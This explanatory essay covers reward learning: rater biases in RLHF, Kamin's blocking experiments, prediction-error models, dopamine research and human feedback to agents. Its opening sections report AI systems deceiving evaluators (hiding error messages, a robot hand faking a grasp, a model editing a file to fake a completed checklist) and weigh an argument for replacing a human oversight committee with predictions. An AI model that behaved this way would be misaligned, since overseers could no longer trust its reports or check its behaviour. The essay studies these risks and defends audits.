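All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people have consistent biases too. Suppose a rater scores each answer at its true quality plus one point for every 100 words. A 100-word answer with a quality of 5 gets 6, and a 300-word answer with a quality of 4 gets 7, so the rater picks the worse answer every time they compare these two.

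This feedback is predictable and perfectly consistent, but it trains the model to repeat the rater's mistake. Another 10,000 comparisons would only give a more exact estimate of the bonus for length. If every extra 100 words lowered an answer's true quality by half a point but raised the rater's opinion of it by half a point, training would keep making the policy's answers longer. A fixed bonus for flattery would have the same kind of effect.

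The most accurate forecast of a rater includes the rater's mistakes. Some conclude that a capable system trained to maximise predicted approval would seek out situations where raters are wrong. Others reply that RLHF changes a pretrained model only a little, particularly with a KL penalty, so the likely result is a somewhat flattering assistant. They disagree largely about how far training moves the policy. Over-optimisation experiments suggest that small moves usually help and large ones can hurt, but those that use a gold reward model measure only errors in predicting the rater, not the rater's own errors.

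To correct a rater's regular mistake, the developer needs evidence unaffected by it, such as an answer key. If the mistake is favoring long answers, comparisons between answers of equal length also work, because the bonus for length cancels and the rater picks the better answer. But the developer must already know that the preference for length is a mistake. The rater's choices alone can't show this, since someone who really valued long answers would choose the same way.

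### Raters who see only part of what the AI did

Raters make some regular mistakes because they don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that installs two pieces of software. The first installation succeeds and the second fails. If the rater sees the error message, they value the result at −4, with +1 for the success and −5 for the failure. If the AI hides the message, the rater sees only the success and values the result at +1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater prefers the version with the hidden error 99.3% of the time, although the second installation failed in both.

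In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and judges by the expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the policy to maximise apparent value. For any policy, on average,

true value = apparent value − overestimation + underestimation

The policy that looks best to a rater may have higher apparent value but lower true value than the truly optimal policy. The rater must then overestimate it more than the optimal policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation. Less underestimation can be overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices true value to make a better impression, for example by filling its output with unnecessary detail. The researchers prove that RLHF leads to at least one of the two whenever what happened fully determines what the rater sees and the resulting policy is not truly optimal.

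Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list earlier experiments in which AI systems misled their evaluators. A simulated robot hand got approval for holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed a checklist was complete. When people had limited time or expertise, other models misled them about the quality of the models' answers and programs.

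Both works propose correcting the feedback with a model of what the rater believed. If developers know that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can count the approval as evidence for holding balls rather than for placing a hand in front of them. Lang, Foote and colleagues found in proof-of-concept experiments that this kind of modelling can improve performance.

Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out how much the rater values each outcome. Suppose a blank screen always makes the rater think success and failure are equally likely. The rater's opinion of the blank screen then reveals only the average of the two values, which is 0 whether the rater values success and failure at +10 and −10 or both at 0. No amount of feedback on blank screens can distinguish these cases, but feedback on a screen that clearly shows success can.

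Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand, and suppose each feature adds to the value in proportion to its strength. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent these beliefs, since nobody can list all the features people care about. The proposal is still theoretical.

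### Must a predictable committee ever meet?

If a model could predict a rater well enough, developers might not need the rater at all. For example, a committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict on each proposal and use the prediction as feedback. If the predictions are accurate, the argument goes, the committee doesn't need to meet. Meeting may even be harmful, because an AI could manipulate the real people involved.

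Supporters of human oversight reply that someone must check whether the predictions are accurate, which requires some human input. People's values also change, and an AI might behave differently after testing. Supporters accept that people could be involved less if checks showed the predictions to be reliable, but they don't accept the AI's own confidence as a substitute for those checks.

The data-processing inequality supports this reply. A simulated verdict contains no information about the committee beyond what the simulator already had, so no number of simulated meetings can reveal that the simulator is wrong. Simulation also doesn't remove the danger of manipulation, because a policy trained on simulated verdicts can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. However, the reply doesn't require the committee to meet about every proposal, since the committee can check a random sample.

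The AI in the earlier example loses 3 for an unapproved action and 0.1 for asking. It faces 10,000 decisions and predicts a 1% chance of refusal for each. It would lose 1,000 by asking every time. The developers could instead audit 300 randomly chosen decisions, and switch to asking every time if the rater refuses seven or more.

- **If the true refusal rate is 1%,** the audit costs 30 and avoids an expected loss of 9, for a net cost of 21. There is also a 3% chance of a false alarm, which adds about 22 to the expected cost.
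- **If the true rate is 5%,** acting without asking loses an extra 0.05 per decision. The audit detects the problem 99% of the time and saves about 495 in total.

If these are the only two possibilities, the audit is worthwhile when the chance of the higher rate is above about 8%.

The sample must be random, because an AI that chose the cases could leave out the ones it gets wrong. But random audits are poor at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, an audit of 300 decisions has about a 3% chance of including one.

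An AI judge could make audits cheaper, but its verdicts need correcting too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's true and false positive rates to correct the estimate. If a judge approves 90% of acceptable answers, 20% of unacceptable ones and 69% overall, the share of acceptable answers is (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 70%. Estimating the two rates requires cases with trusted labels, and the rates may differ between kinds of answers.

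An audit by the original raters tests only whether the forecast matches their judgement. If they all favour long answers, or none of them can see a hidden error message, an accurate forecast will pass even though the policy is behaving badly. The auditor would need the complete log to catch the failed installation.

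## Conditioning experiments in which a predicted reward teaches nothing

In a conditioning experiment, an animal repeatedly experiences a cue, such as a light or a noise, followed by an outcome, such as food or a mild shock. In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that if an animal already expects the outcome because of one cue, it learns little about a second cue added to the first. This effect, called blocking, contradicts classical theories, which held that an animal learns to connect a cue and an outcome simply because they occur together.

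### Kamin's rats

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, describes experiments on rats that had learned to press a bar for food. While a rat was pressing, he turned on a cue for three minutes and then gave a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so he measured learning by

suppression ratio = presses during the cue / (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it)

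A ratio of 0.5 means the cue has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing altogether. The cues were a light, a noise, or both together. In the final test, Kamin turned on the light alone.

| Training | Median suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then both, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Both, 8 trials, then noise alone, 16 trials | 0.25 |
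| Noise alone, 16 trials, then both with a stronger shock, 8 trials | 0.14 |
| Noise alone, 8 trials, then both, 8 trials, all with the stronger shock | 0.36 |

The first two groups had the same eight trials with the light. A rat that normally pressed 100 times in three minutes would press about 5 times at a ratio of 0.05 and about 82 times at 0.45. The rats that already knew the noise therefore showed almost no fear of the light, and no more than the third group, which had never seen the light before the test. The ratio for these groups is slightly below 0.5 because an unfamiliar light is mildly distracting. Blocking was also complete when Kamin swapped the roles of the light and the noise.

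The fourth group received the noise-only trials after the trials with both cues. These rats learned less than the first group, but Kamin's control groups showed that the longer delay before the test caused the difference.

The rats did notice the light, which ruled out his first explanation, that they missed it because they were attending to the familiar noise. When he first added the light, the median ratio of 153 trained rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, before the shock could have had any effect. Rats could also use the light when it carried new information. If no shock followed the noise and light together, the ratio reached 0.31 by the second trial, while rats that heard the noise alone without a shock were still at 0.02.

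Increasing the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light was added removed most of the blocking. The stronger shock alone can't explain this, because rats that had received it from the start still showed blocking. Kamin concluded that an outcome produces learning only if it surprises the animal and so causes some "mental work".

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. Each cue has a value V, which measures how much of the outcome it predicts. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes by

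change in V = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the values of all cues present)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose the outcome is 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. The prediction from the noise starts at 0, rises to 0.3 after one trial and 0.51 after two, and reaches 1 − 0.7ⁿ after n trials. After ten trials it is 0.972, so the error is 0.028.

If we now add the light, both cues change by 30% of the error on each trial, so they split the remaining error equally and the light can never gain more than 0.014. If we had presented both cues together from the start, they would have split the whole outcome and each reached 0.5, about 35 times as much.

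Blocking follows because the cues share one prediction. If each cue had its own prediction error, the light would reach 0.94 after eight trials whatever the rat already knew about the noise.

The rule also fits several of Kamin's other results. If training on the noise stops after three trials, the noise has a value of 0.66 and the light can still gain 0.17. This matches the partial blocking Kamin found after shorter training. If the stronger shock counts as 2, the error when the light appears is 1.03, and the light can gain 0.51.

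When no shock follows the combination, the error is negative. The light's value falls to about −0.49, which cancels the 0.49 that remains for the noise. The noise alone should then still frighten the rat more than if the rat had heard only the noise during the trials without shocks. After eight such trials, the ratio for the noise was 0.17 in rats that had experienced the combination and 0.33 in rats that had heard only the noise.

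*Lecture 09 Rescorla Wagner rule* (Braun, 2021) lists other effects that the rule covers, including extinction, the loss of a learned response when rewards stop, and overshadowing, in which a strong cue prevents learning about a weak one even without earlier training. After Kamin trained rats with a light and a quiet noise together, their ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. If the learning rate is 0.3 for the light and 0.03 for the noise, the rule gives the light 91% of the total value and the noise 9%.

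### Prediction errors at each moment

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, so it can't represent when a reward arrives. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version that can, called temporal-difference learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, set out the method. The value at time t is the expected sum of the current and future rewards r, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

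V(t) = E[r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …]

An animal that wanted to check this prediction directly would have to wait for all the rewards. But everything after the first term is γ times the value at the next moment, so correct predictions satisfy V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]. The temporal-difference error measures the departure from this:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The error can be positive even if there is no reward at that moment, because the animal's prospects may have improved.

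Suppose a reward of 1 arrives two steps after a cue that the animal can't predict. The learning rate is again 0.3, γ is 1, and each moment after the cue has its own value. On the first trial, the only error is at the reward, and it raises the value of the halfway point to 0.3. On the second trial, the animal expects 0.3 more at the halfway point than it did a moment before, and this error of 0.3 begins to raise the value of the cue.

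| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error halfway | Error at the time of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 21, with no reward | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

With training, the error moves from the reward to the cue. Omitting an expected reward then causes a negative error when the reward was due. The same mechanism explains why a cue that predicts food can itself train an animal to respond to an earlier cue.

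### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine is a chemical that some midbrain neurons release across large parts of the brain. Schultz and colleagues compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. This is the pattern in the table, and Schultz and colleagues found such responses in 55% to 80% of dopamine neurons.

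The neurons don't match the simple model perfectly. When juice came half a second early or late, they responded to it again, as the model predicts. But firing fell at the usual time only if the juice was late. In the model, it should also fall after early juice, because reward is still predicted at the usual time, unless the early reward cancels that prediction. Schultz and colleagues also note that the neurons mostly respond to rewards and not to unpleasant events, and that they don't distinguish between kinds of reward. An animal that learned from this signal alone might go to food when it was thirsty.

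These recordings show that dopamine follows prediction errors in ordinary training, when the number of pairings and the animal's expectations grow together. Blocking separates the two. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, tested it on two monkeys in three stages:

1. Picture A came before juice, and picture B came before nothing.
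2. The researchers added picture X to A and picture Y to B. Juice followed both pairs equally often.
3. They showed X and Y alone, without juice.

The monkeys licked for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 milliseconds after X. Eye tracking showed that they had looked at both. Trials with A alone and with B alone continued throughout, which should strengthen the contrast. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, B's value must stay at 0 because B alone never brings juice, so Y eventually gets the whole value of 1, while X gets nothing.

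Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 came to respond to Y but not X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded only to X. Most of the 16 had also responded to B before it had preceded juice, so some of their response to X may have come from its general resemblance to rewarded pictures. Responses to the juice also fitted the theory, though less clearly. Early in the second stage, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the unexpected juice after B and Y, and 9 of the 38 responded to the expected juice after A and X. When Waelti and colleagues omitted the juice, firing fell in 30 of the 85 neurons after Y and in only one after X.

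### Creating a prediction error with light

A dopamine response can accompany learning without causing it. To test whether it does cause learning, researchers need to change the firing of dopamine neurons at precise moments, which optogenetics made possible. This technique makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that researchers can activate them through an optical fibre in the brain. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used it to produce artificial prediction errors in rats.

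The rats first learned over about two weeks that they could get sugar water from a port while a certain sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Because the sound already predicted the sugar water, the rats should have learned little about the light. In one group, the researchers used laser pulses to activate dopamine neurons for one second each time a rat received sugar water. In a second group, they activated the neurons between trials instead. A third group received the laser pulses but lacked the gene that makes the neurons sensitive to them.

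The main result depends on one trial in 28 rats, the first in which the light came on alone. On that trial, the first group spent more time in the port than either of the others. Over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In a preliminary experiment on ordinary blocking, by contrast, blocked rats differed from controls over three trials (p = 0.003) but not reliably on the first (p = 0.095).

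The researchers found larger effects when they activated the neurons at times when their firing should have fallen. Rats normally stop going to the port soon after water or nothing replaces the sugar. With activation at the time of the expected sugar, they kept visiting the port for longer, and some of the difference remained the next day without activation. Their responses still weakened, perhaps because the activation didn't fully cancel the natural fall in firing.

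Steinberg and colleagues considered whether the activation simply made the sugar more valuable, which would also produce a prediction error. They paired the activation with one of two flavours of sugar water, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

The experiments leave open what the rats had learned. In the temporal-difference account, a positive error adds value to the cues that came before it. But an animal can also learn which event follows which, without any change in value. Sharpe and colleagues tested which kind of learning artificial dopamine activity causes in three experiments with rats, reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020). Cues that came before the dopamine activity did not gain value, but the rats connected them with the events that followed, even when those events were neutral cues. However,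 *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes monkeys that came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine activation to one followed by juice alone. So artificial dopamine activity can cause learning, but whether it teaches value isn't settled.

### Surprise and attention

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict latent inhibition. If an animal hears a tone many times without consequences, it later learns more slowly that the tone predicts food. Under the rule, the animal should learn nothing in the first stage, because it expects no reward and gets none. The prediction error is 0, so the tone's value stays at 0, the same as a new tone's. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first experiences a tone followed by a light, then learns that the light predicts food. Afterward it responds to the tone as well, so it must have learned something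 in the first stage, although there was no reward to predict. Gershman (2017) points out that dopamine neurons respond in both procedures, even where the reward prediction error should be zero.

Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed that surprise affects learning by changing how much attention an animal gives to a cue. An animal attends to a cue while its consequences are uncertain and ignores it once they are predictable. Surprise is the absolute size of the last prediction error, so an unexpected reward and an unexpected omission both increase attention. Suppose attention to a new tone starts at 1 and moves 30% of the way towards the size of the latest error on each trial. After ten tones with no consequences, attention has fallen to 0.03, so the animal will learn little from the first pairing with food.

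This theory explains blocking differently. On the first trial with both cues, the light is new and the rat should learn about it. Its attention to the light then falls, because it expected the shock that followed. Kamin had found evidence of this pattern with a more sensitive test, which measured how quickly rats learned when the light alone preceded a shock. Over four trials, blocked rats had a median ratio of 0.28, compared with 0.38 for rats that had never seen the light, so the blocked rats had learned something. But a third group, which had seen the light with the noise only once, also had 0.28, so all the learning had happened on the first of the eight trials.

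Another of Kamin's experiments suggests a role for attention. He gave rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after each trial with both cues, and they learned about the light. Untrained rats learned no faster with the extra shock, so it didn't simply make the outcome stronger. It may have made rats think back to the light, or made them more alert on the next trial. Kamin couldn't tell which from this experiment.

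Nicholas Mackintosh had proposed the opposite rule in 1975, that animals attend more to cues that predict reliably. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a test of the two rules. After a cue has reliably predicted a reward, an animal should learn something new about the cue faster if Mackintosh is right and slower if Pearce and Hall are. Some models combine both rules, and signed errors and attention could also both play a part. Waelti and colleagues argue that dopamine activity fits a signed error better, since dopamine neurons fire more for unexpected rewards and less when an expected reward is omitted, but this doesn't exclude a separate attention signal elsewhere in the brain.

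### Failures to replicate blocking

In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments in which they failed to find blocking, and questioned whether it is as robust as textbooks suggest. Soto objected to their reasoning and methods. Maes and colleagues acknowledged some problems of interpretation but maintained that the failures were meaningful and that researchers should investigate which conditions produce blocking.

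Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, names three features of their methods that may have contributed: how noticeable and independent the cues were, the use of several test trials, and reliance on a single control procedure. Kamin's own cues came from different senses, and training with one didn't affect later learning about the other, which he considered a probable condition for blocking in both directions. He used only the first test trial, because later ones without a shock add little. He also compared blocked rats with several control groups.

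These objections could explain the failures, but they also limit what the original experiments show. If blocking requires particular cues and a particular test, it is weaker evidence for a general law of learning.

The effect can also be small. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023), 200 people judged which foods caused an allergy. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average estimate was 0.55 for blocked foods and 0.61 for comparison foods, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 24 people, the chance would be about 11%, so repeated failures would not be surprising. Kamin's effect in rats was far larger, so low statistical power can't explain a failure to reproduce his result.

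### Learning backwards from rewards

Some researchers reject the prediction-error account of dopamine altogether. An animal can learn prospectively, by estimating how often a reward follows a cue, or retrospectively, by estimating how often the cue came before a reward. If a tone sounds 100 times, food follows 50 times and the animal gets no other food, the prospective estimate is 50% and the retrospective estimate is 100%. Retrospective learning is useful for finding causes because the animal has to look back only when something important has happened.

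Jeong and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that animals learn in this way and that dopamine signals when an event has a cause worth learning about. They ran eight tests to distinguish their model, ANCCR, from temporal-difference learning. They report that in every animal, all eight results challenged the temporal-difference account and were consistent with ANCCR.

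Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards, which weaken the link between a cue and its reward. In the tone example, 50 extra portions of food would reduce the retrospective figure from 100% to 50%, whether or not another cue came before them. In temporal-difference learning, unannounced food raises what the animal expects before the tone, so the tone adds less to that expectation. If a light announces the extra food, the animal can attribute that food to the light. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the link more, as temporal-difference learning predicts.

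*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same. If every reward still follows one of these cues, the shared association survives and protects the original one. This could explain the result, but it adds an assumption to the retrospective model. To support this explanation, researchers would need to show that the more animals generalise between the cues, the better the original association is protected.

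### The time between rewards

A second challenge comes from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), who found in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that mice learned from each pairing in proportion to the time between rewards. The same was true of punishments and of changes in the dopamine response. Over a fixed period, total learning therefore didn't depend on the number of pairings.

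Suppose one mouse gets a cue followed by a reward every minute for an hour, and another gets the same pairing every ten minutes. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the cue a value of 0.45 after the first mouse's 60 pairings and 0.06 after the second mouse's six. According to the new finding, the second mouse learns ten times as much from each pairing. Raising its learning rate to 0.1 brings its value to 0.47, nearly the same as the first mouse's.

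The finding rules out a learning rate that is the same for every pairing in these mice, but prediction errors could still determine what they learn if the learning rate grew with the interval between rewards. Burke and colleagues instead explain their results with a retrospective model, ANCCR. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory of earlier events in ANCCR fades more slowly when rewards are further apart, so the model already depends on this interval.

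The interval between trials also affects dopamine after learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), mice ran along a virtual hallway to reach sugar water. With long pauses between runs, dopamine responded more strongly when the hallway appeared. Dopamine rose gradually during the run only when the pauses were short. The hallway and the reward were the same in both conditions, so a model of these responses needs to represent the time between trials as well as the trial itself.

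### What is established about animals

There is good evidence that pairing a cue with a reward isn't enough for learning and that an animal's expectations can greatly reduce what it learns. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the theory of Pearce and Hall both account for this, but with different mechanisms. Researchers still dispute how often blocking occurs outside favourable conditions, and even Kamin's blocked rats learned a little about the light.

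It is also well established that many dopamine neurons respond more to unexpected rewards than to expected ones, and that activating these neurons at the right time can produce lasting changes in behaviour. Researchers do not yet know whether the brain uses this activity to update predictions of value, to record which events go together or to trace rewards back to their causes. The experiments on the time between rewards show that an animal can learn much more from the same prediction error when rewards are rare, so even a correct account of these errors would not fully explain learning.

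## What prediction-error theories do and do not show about training AI

Animals learn little from a reward they already expect. Similarly, a reward model learns little from a person whose judgements it can already predict, and a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a policy will earn, stops learning from judgements it can predict. The policy itself can still learn from that person, even when the judgements are predictable.

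### Reward models

Let y be 1 if the rater picks answer A and 0 if the rater picks B, and let P be the predicted probability of A. The loss for one comparison is minus the log-probability of the rater's choice. As we found when working out Fisher information, under the Bradley-Terry formula this log-probability changes at the rate y − P as the gap between the scores (A's minus B's) grows. Training therefore moves the gap in proportion to y − P, which is the prediction error. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99, picking A pushes the gap up by 0.01 and picking B pushes it down by 0.99, both multiplied by the learning rate.

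Learning from surprise depends on the logarithm in the loss. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the raters' choices differs from maximising their average log-probability. Without the logarithm, the gradient is P(1 − P) instead of 1 − P. A model would then learn almost nothing from its worst mistakes, such as giving the rater's choice a probability of 0.01, because the gradient would be about 0.01 instead of 0.99.

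If the score is a weighted sum of features, such as length and accuracy, each weight changes by

learning rate × (y − P) × (feature in A − feature in B)

This has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because all the features share one error. If a feature is unrelated to the raters' choices, training raises and lowers its weight by amounts that cancel on average. *ENCORE* (2025), a method for combining the scores of several safety rules, uses this to argue that training hardly changes the weight of a rule whose scores have high entropy. But a safety rule with high entropy can still be informative. If it favours A in half of all comparisons, it has a full bit of entropy, and it could still match the rater every time.

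Noisy raters, like the marker who tosses a coin, keep causing prediction errors after the model has nothing left to learn. If raters pick A 84% of the time and the learning rate stays at 0.1, the predicted probability fluctuates around 84% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Developers can reduce this fluctuation by lowering the learning rate during training. If they repeat the same comparisons many times, the model may memorise the raters' mistakes, which reduces its errors on those comparisons but worsens its judgement of new ones.

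Learning can also stop while individual predictions are still wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three answers. Suppose, for instance, that A beats B 52.5% of the time, A beats C 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62.2% of the time. No set of scores fits all three figures. The best fit puts B above A, although A wins more of their direct comparisons, and it is off by about four percentage points on every pair. Training stops there because each answer's errors on its two pairs cancel.

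### Critics and policies

Suppose a checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, and a policy is right half the time. Suppose also that a reward model and a critic have both learned everything they can.

| | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's prediction error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's prediction error | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Push on the policy's log-odds of a right answer | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

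The reward model receives the finished answer, so it can predict the mark exactly. The critic predicts the mark before the policy answers, so its best prediction is 0.5. Its errors continue but average out to zero, so it has nothing left to learn.

The policy's errors don't cancel in this way, because the update multiplies each error by the direction that makes the answer the policy gave more probable. A negative error after a wrong answer therefore also raises the odds of a right one. As we saw with the policy gradient, the update shrinks when nearly all the answers earn the same mark, not when someone can forecast the marks. So a policy that passes 99% of the time learns little from a reward it expects because nearly all its answers pass, not because the checker is predictable.

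Kamin's rats got the shock whatever they did, so his experiments tested how animals learn to predict an outcome. The experiments are therefore a better comparison for a critic or a reward model than for a policy, which has to learn what to do.

### Blocking in neural networks

Because the same error updates every feature's weight, a reward model can show something like blocking. Suppose its score has one weight for length and one for accuracy. At first the answers differ only in length, and raters always prefer the longer one. Training continues until the model gives their choice a 99% probability, which takes a length weight of 4.6. From then on, the preferred answer is always one unit longer and one unit more accurate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the accuracy weight needs about 3,200 comparisons to reach 1, compared with about 40 without the earlier training.

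Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the added cue can gain only a little value. But here the accuracy weight can keep growing, because the predicted probability never reaches 1, so some error always remains.

A similar effect can occur when a network trains on both features from the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation". In its example, every item in a class has one feature and only some have a second. The network soon classifies the items by the common feature. Items that also have the rarer feature then produce little error, so the network learns that feature slowly. This is closer to overshadowing than to blocking, because the network had no earlier training on one feature alone.

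*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the effect more precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength in a simplified network trained with the same kind of loss as a reward model.

They also demonstrate it with two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift allowed a straight line to separate them, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position, even with longer training.

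In a more realistic test, a network sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so being male was a good clue that someone had dark hair. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but 40.4% of the time for the group it handled worst. Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large scores, which limits how much the network can gain by becoming more confident. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. They had to tune four settings to get this result.

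Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but 25% of the labels were wrong, so a digit's shape matched its label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty.

However, a network that had learned both features perfectly would also have failed this test. If errors in colour and shape are independent, colour is right in about 65% of the training examples where the two disagree, so a network does best on the training data by following colour. Low test accuracy therefore doesn't show that colour prevented the network from learning shape. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the test data to choose settings for all the methods they compared.

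As they point out, ignoring weaker features can help by preventing overfitting. Whether it does depends on what the stronger feature is. If a chess book marks the best move in each position with a red arrow, a network can predict every move by learning to read the arrows, and training then does little to teach it chess.

Recent papers extend the idea to language models, but some of their arguments describe other effects. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that transformers, the usual networks for language models, learn grammatical features quickly and that this masks features of meaning. Its proof approximates the loss as a quadratic bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In such a bowl, a network moves along a shallow direction at the same rate whether or not it has finished moving along the steep ones. The proof explains why some features take longer to learn, but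 not why learning one would slow another.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy, common tokens use up training before the model learns rare, important ones. It states that the average gradient is much larger for an easy token than for a hard one. Once a model has learned the easy tokens, however, the gradient should usually be larger for a hard token. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.99 has an error of 0.01, while one that it gives a probability of 0.1 has an error of 0.9. At these probabilities, easy tokens could still account for most of the total error if there were more than 90 of them for each hard one.

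The effect may also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small but steady error can still produce a full-sized step. If there were no rater noise in the length and accuracy example, the accuracy weight would grow about as fast after the earlier training as without it. But Adam made no difference to the network that ignored vertical position, where no single weight corresponds to a feature. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares several optimisers and reports that networks' responses to competing features are partly the same across them and partly different.

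None of these experiments repeats Kamin's two-stage design. Researchers could repeat it with a reward model by training one copy on pairs of answers that differ only in length, then on pairs that differ in length and in other ways. They would train a second copy only on the latter pairs and test both copies on answers of equal length.

### Feedback that depends on what the trainer expects

The calculations so far assume that a given output always gets the same feedback. But people may praise an action when it is an improvement and criticise the same action when they expected better, in which case their feedback would already be a prediction error.

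TAMER, a framework for training agents with live feedback, assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of the action. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts it with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as an advantage, so the feedback also depends on the agent's current behavior.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH and tested this assumption on people recruited online. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path without crossing forbidden cells. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third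 round every dog took the same acceptable detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that third round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest path | −10.8 | −18 |

People therefore tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically significant. Tiredness can't explain this difference, because all three groups had given feedback for two rounds.

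The results don't fit a pure prediction error, though. In the second group the dog behaved as it always had, so the error should have been about zero, but this group gave the most negative feedback. The trainers may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with its past behaviour, or they may have lost patience. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

If such feedback follows the advantage, it will change as the agent improves. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. When the agent almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage is about −5 and the best one's is near 0. A trainer who gave feedback in this way would first praise the middle action, later criticise it, and gradually stop praising the best one.

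Treating such feedback as a plain reward can make an agent unlearn good behaviour. TAMER learns to predict the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose many rapid rewards have raised its prediction for staying still to 10, while its prediction for moving forward is 5. The trainer then gives a single reward of 1 for staying still. This pulls the prediction for staying still towards 1, and if that prediction falls below 5, the agent starts to move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently on a robot. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more probable.

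An agent that adds up its rewards can also exploit them. If an owner praises a dog for each step towards the house and doesn't punish it enough for stepping back, the dog can earn unlimited praise by walking back and forth. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that 36 of 39 people gave feedback with at least one such loop when they judged single steps taken by different dogs.

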